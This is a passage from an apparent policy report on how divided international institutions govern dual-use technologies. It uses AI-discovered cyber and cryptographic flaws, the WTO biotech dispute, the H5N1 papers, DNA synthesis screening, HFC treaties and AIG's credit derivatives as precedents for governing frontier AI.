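The quick reaction in finance doesn't show that other sectors would react quickly, because finance has an unusually dense set of international institutions. Its central bankers and supervisors meet regularly, and many of them can give orders to the firms they supervise. Energy, health and telecommunications have no close equivalent of the FSB. The WHO and the ITU have nearly worldwide membership, but neither coordinates a comparable group of supervisors with direct powers over the computer systems of hospitals or phone companies. The Five Eyes advice was useful in all three sectors, but it came from five rich allied countries rather than a global body.

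The financial sector can't protect itself alone either. Adrian and colleagues stress that banks depend on electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing and transport, and that problems can spread between these sectors and finance in both directions. They recommend that each government coordinate cyber defence across its critical sectors, with joint exercises and clear responsibilities. This would improve coordination within a country but would do less about dependencies across borders, such as a bank in Kenya that relies on a cloud provider in Ireland.

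Faster patching is one reason somebody has to look across sectors. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A regulator gives good advice when it tells its own sector to install updates sooner, but if they all do, there is less time for anyone to notice a bad update.

### Who could use the model outside the United States?

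Britain was in the best position of any foreign government whose role is public. AISI could test Mythos Preview almost immediately after its announcement, and possibly before. By August, the British and American governments had arrangements to see frontier models before public release, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

Other defenders depended on Anthropic's choices. Its Project Glasswing gave the model to technology companies and financial firms so they could find and fix flaws. The project started with 12 founding partners, $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source software security. When a partner fixes a flaw in shared software, its other users around the world benefit too. But Adrian and colleagues warn that the defensive tools may remain concentrated in a few places and institutions.

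Poorer countries could lose the most from this. Their banks run much of the same software as banks in New York, but often have fewer security staff and install fixes later. Many also use custom programs from small suppliers. AI tools may be less effective against these unfamiliar programs, but the suppliers tend to be slow to fix them.

Access can also end suddenly. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper arguing that the US government has shown it can have powerful American models withdrawn from service. A foreign bank or power company that builds its defences around such a model therefore depends on that government's continued consent as well as on the developer.

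### Who learned about the cryptographic weaknesses?

International bodies had a much smaller visible role in December. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography in recent months. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, they have always existed, and no ordinary software update can remove them. The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

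The companies told the US government about the discovery first and consulted it closely about what to make public and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then heard from its American partner through classified channels, on a date that neither government has given. American agencies informed the public in two notices on 2 December. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he said questions about who had made it were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency. The companies identified themselves two days later.

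This way of releasing the news caused some confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new cryptographic standards meant to replace today's. The American notices concerned separate work on weaknesses in current cryptography, but did not make this clear. Those weaknesses are a reason to move to the new standards quickly, but a reader who confused them with the attack in Anthropic's paper might have decided to wait.

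The two American notices were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that three agencies jointly saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's separate notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if only a few well-equipped attackers could exploit the weaknesses for now, but a hospital manager in Brazil would have struggled to judge how worried to be.

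No international body is known to have played a part. One may have been told privately, since the NCSC's own briefing was secret until Whitehouse mentioned it, but none had a clear right to the information. The EU came closest to having one, because its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. But discovering a mathematical weakness is not clearly an incident, and the Act may not have applied to these models before their release.

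There is a good argument for telling very few people about a weakness in cryptography, because it is most dangerous while everyone still relies on the flawed method, and each additional person who knows the details might leak or exploit them. The FSB's members include China and Russia, and the ITU has 194 member states. An international body with a right to early warning would have to either share the secret with rival governments or keep it from some of its own members. A central AI agency would face the same problem.

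The present arrangement has its own conflict of interest, however. The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking codes, so it could gain from a delay in warning other countries. Nothing public suggests that this happened, and the American agencies did issue a warning. But outsiders can't check how long the government knew before then, because the companies have also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries.

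Secrecy may not last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third developer could well do the same, and it might not tell anyone. The companies gave a similar reason for hurrying: "American labs are not the only research labs".

Organizations can protect themselves without knowing the undisclosed details of the new weaknesses. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. Sectoral bodies can therefore tell banks, airlines and hospitals to switch to them now. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems moving sooner.

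Sectoral bodies can't easily manage the switch to new cryptography separately, because both ends of a connection have to support the same methods. A bank that finishes switching in 2027 must still use the old methods with a phone company that finishes in 2032, or stop communicating with it. Each regulator can set a sensible deadline for its own sector and still leave many of its firms' connections exposed for years. No international body has the authority to set one timetable for all sectors.

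## What happened when genetic engineering was divided among several international bodies?

Genetic engineering is the closest precedent for general-purpose AI. Scientists can use the same techniques to make medicines, crops and weapons, so the subject never had one obvious home. Governments divided it among trade, environmental, health and weapons institutions, most of which already existed. (The quarrel over who owns plant genes was a separate one.)

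The WTO treats modified crops and foods as goods. Its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) lets a country restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health. The country must normally base the restriction on scientific evidence and a risk assessment, though it may act provisionally when there is too little evidence.

Governments negotiated more cautious rules under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and more than 130 countries adopted them as the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000. It covers living modified organisms, such as seeds, that cross borders. It lets an importing country act against a possible harm before scientists are certain of it.

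Food safety went to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO and the FAO run together. In 2003 its members agreed on how to assess food from modified organisms, even though some of them were then in disputes with each other over imports. Labelling was harder, and they took about two decades to agree on a text.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production". Alexanian, Berman and colleagues argue convincingly in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) that this wording covers engineered agents as well as natural ones.

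### The trade dispute over modified crops

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the WTO in 2003. They challenged the general halt, delays to particular products, and some EU members' national bans on products the EU had already approved. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, consider the case a harder test of the WTO's dispute system than any before it.

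The EU wanted the WTO panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the Cartagena Protocol. The panel refused and explained why in its report, *European Communities* (2006). It started from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account other relevant rules of international law that are "applicable in the relations between the parties".

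The panel therefore had to decide who "the parties" were. It concluded that they were the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which in this case meant all WTO members. The United States had not signed the Protocol, and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. Since the Protocol did not bind these three members, the panel had no duty to consider it. The panel also set aside the Convention on Biological Diversity, because the United States had never ratified it.

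The panel had a good reason for this reading, because a state would be unlikely to agree that a treaty it had chosen not to join could change its obligations under another. But the reading also means that a single WTO member can relieve a panel of the duty to consider an environmental treaty by staying out of it, and almost no environmental treaty binds every member.

The panel took no position on disputes in which the other treaty bound every country involved and all of them wanted the panel to use it. A trade-law blog post, *WTO and MEAs* (2007), suggests that the panel was very happy to avoid a harder ruling because not every party to the dispute had joined the environmental treaties.

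The panel also accepted that it could consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, for the ordinary meaning of a word. It asked seven organisations for help with definitions, including Codex, the WHO and the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. These bodies could therefore influence how the panel understood terms, but not which rules it applied.

The EU lost on fairly narrow grounds. The panel found that the general halt had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedure and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel did not rule on whether modified food was safe or whether the EU's approval procedure was lawful in general. It also declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law.

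The Protocol might not have helped the EU anyway. It lets a country make a decision despite uncertainty, but the EU's main offence was failing to make decisions. It also requires importing countries to assess risks, which the countries with national bans had not done adequately. The two sets of rules could still conflict in another case. A country might comply with the Protocol when it refuses a seed because the science is uncertain, and then have to defend the refusal under the SPS Agreement.

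The Protocol's negotiators foresaw this problem but failed to resolve it. They wrote in the preamble that the Protocol does not change countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements, then added that this did not make it subordinate to those agreements, so each side could quote the statement it preferred. Raustiala and Victor's work on plant genes would lead us to expect both this kind of wording and the delay that followed. The panel took three years to report, by which time the EU had resumed approvals. According to a WTO news item (2010), the EU said in December 2010 that it had authorised 34 modified organisms since the panel began, while the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August.

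By the earlier test questions, the failure was a conflict between different bodies' rules, not a gap in coverage. Several bodies had a mandate over modified crops. Regulators could see each product because companies had to apply for approval, and they could act before farmers planted it. The case supports the claim that division makes coordination harder. It gives little support to the claim that dangers go unregulated before use, because a modified crop already has a use when a company asks to sell it.

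### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is closer to the problem of AI models in training, because there was no product to approve and the danger came from the knowledge itself. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how they had modified the virus so that it could spread between mammals. Critics feared that somebody might use the published methods to make a weapon, or that another laboratory might repeat the work and have an accident.

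The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, acted first. In December 2011 it recommended leaving key details out of the papers, though it had no power to require this. *Science versus Spin* (2012), a commentary on the affair, explains that the board advised the US government to recommend the changes to the journals' editors. The journals and researchers agreed to the changes anyway.

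The WHO also warned, in a statement on 30 December, that the new research could undermine a framework its members had just agreed on for preparing for flu pandemics. Under this framework, countries share virus samples and benefits such as vaccines. National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the warning in its list of official statements.

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

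The WHO then brought together a group of mostly flu specialists in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, and the group favoured publishing the papers in full. Dutch officials had treated even this discussion as an export of sensitive technology. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports that they licensed a small group of health experts to receive the information, under strict conditions. The Dutch government wanted to weigh the risk of spreading the knowledge against the public health benefits before anyone released it more widely.

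On 7 March six Dutch ministers signed a letter confirming that Fouchier's university would need an export licence to send details of the research outside the EU. Publishing the details counted as exporting them, so the campaign group Third World Network called the requirement a de facto ban on publishing without government approval. No European government had previously demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript.

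The American board reversed its decision on 30 March and cleared revised versions of both papers. Fouchier said in April that he would submit his without a Dutch permit, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012) reported that the government granted the permit ten days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

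The dispute ended without settling the legal question. A Dutch court supported the government's position, but an appeals court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* raises the question of whether the annulment put the whole debate back where it started.

No international body had the authority to approve or forbid the experiments, or to decide whether the journals should publish the results. The Biological Weapons Convention did not prohibit the work, because the researchers had a peaceful purpose, and the convention has no organisation that reviews experiments. The WHO could gather experts and publish their advice. EU export law gave the Dutch government power over only one of the two papers, and only after the experiments were finished.

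The experiments were also hard to detect before they were done. The American board examined them only after the teams had written up their results. Because the journals were willing to wait, there was still time to discuss publication, but it was too late to discuss whether the teams should do the work.

The bodies that did respond also disagreed. Flu specialists in Geneva wanted disclosure, while ministers in The Hague wanted to consider the weapons risk first. As with the split between trade and environment ministries over plant genes, the answer depended partly on who was deciding. The main gap was that no international body could have reviewed the experiments beforehand. Overlap did not cause this gap, which would have remained even if the WHO and the Dutch government had agreed completely.

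A supporter of the divided system could reply that the improvised process worked. The board corrected itself after hearing new evidence, and no known attack or accident followed from the papers. A single authority might have suppressed useful research and found it harder to reverse its decision. This is a fair point, but the process depended on two academic teams and two journals being willing to wait. Cyber defenders relied on the same kind of goodwill when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

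Governments have since written rules that cover the experiments themselves, but these rules are national. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes an American policy of 28 July 2026 that restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a biological agent more harmful. Earlier American rules relied on a short list of pathogens. The new policy defines its scope by what the research could lead to, which is closer to what a regulator of frontier models would have to do.

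### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company as text and receive the DNA by post. Before filling the order, the company screens it by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and by checking who the customer is. Staff then review the few orders that look suspicious, so screening doesn't delay most scientists.

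The need to screen orders for synthetic DNA was clear early on. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not checked the order properly, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

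The Biological Weapons Convention already requires its members to take "any necessary measures" to stop people within their territory from making such weapons. Alexanian and colleagues argue that governments should therefore require screening. Two of the four work for an organisation that promotes screening, but the treaty's text supports their argument. Members have discussed screening at their meetings since 2009 but have never adopted an agreed text specifically about it. Some members worry about access to the technology. Iran, for example, told a 2015 meeting that new science must not become a pretext for trade restrictions. The convention also has no inspectors who could check a DNA supplier.

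National laws also left a gap. Alexanian and colleagues looked at the countries where they knew DNA suppliers operated. All these countries controlled exports of some genetic material, but most of their domestic lists covered only whole pathogens. A supplier might therefore need a licence to send a piece of DNA abroad but not to send it within the country.

Private organisations did much of the work that the treaty's members had left undone. In 2009 two industry groups published codes for screening DNA orders. One of the groups, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, now has 34 members in nine countries. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. In March 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard under which all DNA producers should screen orders, but no country has to adopt it.

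The same year, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, released free screening software, the Common Mechanism. IBBIS developed the tool with experts from four continents and based it in Switzerland so that the tool would not seem to belong to any one national system. Small suppliers that cannot afford biosecurity staff can now run a basic check.

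Screening coverage is still limited. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because the largest suppliers commonly screen and others may do so without advertising it. But tests have shown that companies with screening can still approve orders they should have stopped.

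A supplier that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster, so it may take customers from more careful competitors. A buyer with something to hide can also look for the least careful supplier, which is forum shopping by a private customer. Each supplier normally sees only its own orders.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a much firmer policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening tools and test suppliers. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block any job that a verified tool has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

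Privately funded buyers remain outside it. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover the whole market, but neither has passed. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter calling for such a law.

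Britain has voluntary guidance on screening. The European Commission has proposed a binding law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled because of a dispute over parts other than screening. China has no national screening policy, though some of its large suppliers have joined the industry consortium.

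Mehta and Hopkins think American buying power could get foreign suppliers to screen DNA orders, which diplomacy has not done. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and suppliers would have to screen to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. This seems plausible for companies that sell to Americans, but a supplier with only local customers would have no reason to change. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

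The original problem was therefore a coverage gap, even though a treaty applied. The convention required its members to prevent weapons but gave no organisation the means to inspect orders, and most governments could not see the suspicious orders that suppliers could. The United States took 24 years after the synthesis of poliovirus to adopt a policy with independent testing and serious penalties, and most countries still have nothing similar. Suppliers and regulators also use different lists of dangerous sequences, so the rules don't yet fit together well.

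Even so, this is the most encouraging of the three cases for people who favour a divided system, because an industry group, a standards body, a non-profit and a few governments narrowed the gap without a new world agency. Screening also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed it with an AI model or copied it from a textbook. But AI tools can design sequences that existing checks may miss, so suppliers need early warning of what new tools can do, and biological rules alone don't give them a right to that warning.

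### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Seeds and DNA are physical, so a customs officer can stop a shipment and a supplier can refuse to send one. Someone who has read a flu paper still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, whereas someone who has copied a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. The nearest equivalent to a DNA supplier is a developer that sells access to its model over the internet, because it can check customers and refuse requests. Those checks don't apply when the weights are stolen or released openly, or when the developer uses the model itself.

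AI is easier to govern than DNA synthesis in one respect, because fewer organisations are involved. Much of the trouble with DNA screening comes from hundreds of small suppliers in countries with no rules. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and most of these companies are in the United States and China, so those two governments could regulate most of the field if they wanted to.

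But scientists also had reasons to disclose their work. The rest of the world found out about Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments because the two wanted to publish, and other laboratories had the expertise to judge the experiments. An AI company may have commercial reasons to keep a model secret, and outsiders may need its permission to examine it.

The strongest reason not to treat genetic engineering as a reassuring precedent is that AI changes much faster. Modified maize changed little during the WTO case, but frontier developers can release several generations of models in the three years the panel needed. They can release dozens in the time between the first synthetic poliovirus and an enforceable American policy on DNA orders.

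## How did divided governance handle nanomaterials, refrigerants and credit derivatives?

Governments have split other subjects besides genetic engineering among several international bodies, and the results have varied a lot. Governments fitted nanomaterials into existing chemicals rules without much trouble. A treaty to protect the ozone layer pushed industry towards refrigerants that heat the climate, and governments took about two decades to correct this. Nobody corrected the problem with credit derivatives until it had helped cause a global financial crisis.

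### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have particles or structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide). At that size a familiar substance can behave differently, partly because smaller particles have more surface area for their weight and can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. Manufacturers use nanomaterials in paint, food, clothing, cosmetics, medical products and batteries, so they don't belong to any single sector.

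In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised regulators to treat nanoparticles of a known chemical as a new substance. ISO responded in 2005 by setting up a committee on nanotechnologies, which works largely on vocabulary and measurement. The OECD followed in September 2006 with a working party on the safety of nanomaterials, within its existing chemicals programme.

By 2013 the OECD's members had concluded that they did not need a separate system for nanomaterials. In its *Recommendation on the Safety Testing and Assessment of Manufactured Nanomaterials* (2013), the OECD asks governments to apply their existing chemicals rules, adapted to the special properties of these materials. The OECD (2025) later found that all fourteen countries that answered its survey had done so, as had the EU.

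However, "adapted" can mean very little. Japan regulates chemicals regardless of particle size and asks companies to report voluntarily on how they manage nanomaterials. Germany said changes to some EU rules, including those on medicines and pesticides, were still pending.

Even so, chemicals rules suited the problem, because many of them apply to a substance before it is made into a product. Companies that sell more than a small amount of a chemical in the EU must register it and supply safety data, and a 2018 amendment requires separate information on nanoforms. OECD countries also accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines, so one new guideline can change practice in dozens of countries. Nanomaterials were used in many sectors, but from the start they had a regulator that could act before they reached products, and few countries have anything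 similar for AI models.

The tests have been slow to arrive. The OECD lists 15 nanomaterial projects completed between 2017 and 2024, but only six were test guidelines, and two of those were updates. The guideline for measuring particle size, the property that defines a nanomaterial, was not ready until 2022, sixteen years after the working party began. Ten of the 15 respondents said the guidelines and guidance still did not cover everything they needed. The OECD says this is because the work is highly technical and depends on which countries are willing to pay for it and lend experts.

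No nanomaterial disaster is known, but it is hard to say how much credit the divided system deserves, because nanomaterials may have been less dangerous than people feared. The lack of a known disaster is also weak evidence of safety, since many of the safety tests don't exist yet. Some long carbon nanotubes have caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and asbestos diseases take decades to appear in people. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, from food because its advisers could no longer rule out damage to DNA. Canadian officials reviewed the evidence and saw no need for a ban.

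The division of labour worked in that everyone knew fairly early who was responsible for what, but it was slow. A standard way to measure nanomaterials took sixteen years, which would have been far too long if nanomaterials in general had turned out to be as harmful as asbestos.

### Refrigerants and the two treaties

Refrigerators and air conditioners once ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, manufacturers moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 1997 governments put them among the gases that rich countries had to limit under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The same governments were encouraging HFCs under one treaty and trying to limit them under another.

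*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives this as a notable example of the harm that follows when no central authority manages overlapping treaties. The example is better for the years after 1997 than for the early years. CFCs also heat the climate, mostly more strongly than the HFCs that replaced them, so a central body responsible for both ozone and climate might well have made the same choice in 1987. After 1997, ammonia, hydrocarbons and carbon dioxide could already replace HFCs in some uses, but neither treaty gave anyone the task of steering industry towards them.

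### A waste gas worth more than the product

The two treaties also conflicted at individual factories. HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and the raw material for Teflon. Making HCFC-22 also produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas that counted under the Kyoto Protocol as 11,700 times its weight in carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries used to release this gas into the air. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, they could burn it instead, earn one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the atmosphere, and sell the credits to polluters in rich countries.

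Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005), in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*, worked out what this would do to the factories. In their middle scenario, a factory that makes one tonne of HCFC-22 also makes 22 kilograms of HFC-23:

- 22 kg × 11,700 ≈ 257 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the factory earns 257 credits.
- At $10 each, the credits sell for about $2,570, of which the factory keeps three-quarters, or $1,930.
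- Burning the gas costs $0.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about $150.
- The factory gains about $1,780.

The tonne of HCFC-22 itself sold for about $1,700. A factory could therefore make money by producing the refrigerant, burning the waste and throwing the refrigerant away. The gain depends heavily on the assumptions, ranging from 11% of the cost of making HCFC-22 in the low scenario to more than four times that cost in the high one.

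To avoid overlap, the climate treaties excluded every gas that the Montreal Protocol controlled. This put HFC-23 under the climate treaties and HCFC-22 under the Montreal Protocol, although the same reactor produces both. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that none of these treaties had a clause that could settle such a conflict. The general rule that a later treaty prevails didn't help, because it applies to treaties on the same subject and these had different aims. Schneider and colleagues thought that only political cooperation between the institutions could solve the problem.

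The first two projects applied for registration in August 2004, and people noticed the problem quickly. That December the climate treaty's members asked for advice on how the projects would affect other treaties, and by February 2005 the board that ran the credits had restricted them to existing factories. It also limited how much waste gas a factory could claim for. These limits closed the worst loophole but left a very large subsidy in place. Destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost roughly $31 million a year, while the credits were worth hundreds of millions. China taxed the credit revenue at 65%, so its government would have lost income if it had ordered factories to destroy the gas instead.

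Some factories seem to have responded to the incentive. The campaign group EIA (2010) described evidence from the factories' own filings that two of them produced more waste gas when they could claim credits than when they could not.

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) argues that critics have exaggerated the harm from these projects. By mid-2015, 19 projects had earned credits for 540 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Some of those credits paid for reductions that were not real, but the limits on credits also meant that growing factories destroyed some HFC-23 without earning credits for it. In the paper's central estimate, the two effects almost exactly cancel out. The paper also corrects the common belief that the credits led companies to build new factories, since new factories were not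 eligible.

This is a useful correction, but the central estimate depends mostly on how soon factories would have started burning HFC-23 without the credits. Across the study's scenarios, the result ranges from 147 million tonnes of extra emissions to 555 million tonnes of extra savings. The calculation covers only HFC-23, so it does not show whether cheaper HCFC-22 harmed the ozone layer. New Zealand stopped its companies from using the credits in December 2012 and the EU followed in 2013, about eight years after the first warnings.

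### The Kigali Amendment

The more lasting fix came through the ozone treaty. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, even though HFCs do not threaten the ozone layer. The amendment took effect in January 2019, 21 years after the Kyoto Protocol. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026), the amendment has 174 ratifications, and many developing countries did not have to freeze their use of HFCs until 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80%. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) puts the expected benefit at 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2100.

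Disagreement over which treaty should cover HFCs was part of the reason for the delay. When small island states and the three North American governments proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol in 2009 and 2010, India and China objected that HFCs belonged under the climate treaty. But they also worried about the price of the alternatives and who would pay for them. Governments agreed on an amendment in 2016, only three years after the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs.

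The Montreal Protocol suited the new refrigerant rules because it already had a fund to help developing countries, a system of trade licences and long experience with the companies that make these gases. Governments closed the gap by widening the Protocol's mandate, which counts against the claim that only a new central agency can close such gaps.

The amendment also required countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from when they ratified it. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, compared countries' reports with atmospheric measurements. HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were about 14,200 tonnes, some 12,000 tonnes more than the reports imply. At the Kyoto conversion rate, the difference is equivalent to about 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The measurements imply emissions of 5,600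 tonnes in eastern China, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country.

*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) suggests that countries have destroyed less of the gas than they reported. Montzka and colleagues are more cautious, because an unknown source could also explain the gap between reported and measured emissions, and the monitoring stations can trace only 43% of the emissions to a region. They note that the two agreed well for about twenty years and began to diverge in 2015. The credits had been a wasteful way to pay for destruction, but somebody had to verify the destruction before a factory got paid.

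Nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, is still in a similar position. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the Montreal Protocol's experts study it, calling it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. Lesotho later withdrew the proposal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### Credit derivatives and AIG

A credit derivative transfers the risk that a borrower will not repay. In the most common kind, a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. A bank can use a swap to protect itself against losses on a loan, but a buyer doesn't need to have made a loan. Swaps therefore share features with banking, securities trading and insurance.

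Banking, securities and insurance each had their own international standard-setter: the Basel Committee, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. In 1996 the three bodies created the Joint Forum, which brought their supervisors together, mainly to deal with financial groups that combined these businesses.

In a 2005 report on credit risk transfer, the Joint Forum rightly asked whether too much risk was building up in particular firms. The supervisors drew partly on discussions with the industry and found no evidence of hidden concentrations.

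By the end of 2007, AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the American insurance group AIG, had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. Swaps on about $379 billion of this protected banks, mostly European, which bought them largely because banking rules let banks with such protection hold less capital. About $78 billion of the debt was in complex securities, many backed by risky American mortgages, and the swaps on these securities caused most of the swap losses.

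Sectoral regulators had mostly left the swaps alone. New York's insurance department decided in 2000 that a swap was not insurance if the buyer could collect without having suffered a loss, so the seller did not need an insurer's reserves. That same year, Congress exempted most such contracts from securities and futures regulation. Bank supervisors oversaw the banks that bought protection but not AIG.

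One regulator, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, did have a mandate over the whole AIG group, because AIG owned a small savings bank. Its acting director told Congress in 2009 that the agency should have acted before December 2005 to stop AIG from selling the swaps. The agency had the authority to do so, but it specialised in savings banks and badly underestimated the danger.

AIG had promised to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, and both happened. On 16 September 2008, the day after rating agencies downgraded the company, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion. The American government eventually committed about $182 billion, which it recovered with a profit. Much of the early money went to the banks that had bought the swaps, including large French and German ones.

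Gaps between regulators can't explain all of this. AIG also lost roughly $20 billion through a programme that lent out securities held by its life insurers, which insurance regulators did supervise.

### Why the Joint Forum was not enough

The Joint Forum could not make firms report their swaps. Traders arranged these contracts privately, so no supervisor could add up what AIG might owe. Neither the Joint Forum nor its three parent bodies could make binding rules.

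Better information might still have changed little, because the American government had chosen to leave the market alone. Links between international bodies could not have closed a gap that their most important member wanted to keep. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the US futures regulator, asked whether private derivatives needed more regulation. Other senior officials opposed her, and Congress stopped her agency from acting.

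Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors had also met since 1999 in the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 created after the Asian financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with members from every G20 country. The FSB's mandate was to look for weaknesses across the financial system and to review the work of the separate standard-setters. Its members promised to apply international standards and to let others review how well they did. Since 2011 it has also published a list of the world's most important banks, which must hold extra capital under the Basel Committee's standards.

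The G20 did not give the FSB power to inspect a firm, demand its records or overrule a national regulator. The FSB decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations. In 2026 it could therefore only urge governments to act on frontier AI.

The FSB's record on derivatives shows what a body like this can achieve. In September 2009 the G20 agreed that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to central databases and put standard contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. National laws made these duties binding, while the FSB tracked progress and named the members that were behind. Many missed the deadline at the end of 2012, and the United States and the EU argued until 2016 about recognising each other's clearing houses. But a firm would now find it much harder to build up a position like AIG's without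 any regulator knowing.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four test questions to each case and lists the HFC-23 credits separately from HFCs as refrigerants, because the failures were different.

| Question | Nanomaterials | HFC refrigerants | HFC-23 credits | Credit derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did any body have a mandate over the source? | Yes, chemicals regulators | Partly: the climate treaties covered emissions, but the ozone treaty did not cover HFCs until 2019 | Split between two treaties | On paper, one American regulator |
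| Could it see the danger? | Partly, because tests were missing | Yes | Yes, from 2004 | No, because it lacked data and expertise |
| Could it act in time? | Unknown, with no disaster so far | No | Partly: quick limits, but years of large payments | No |
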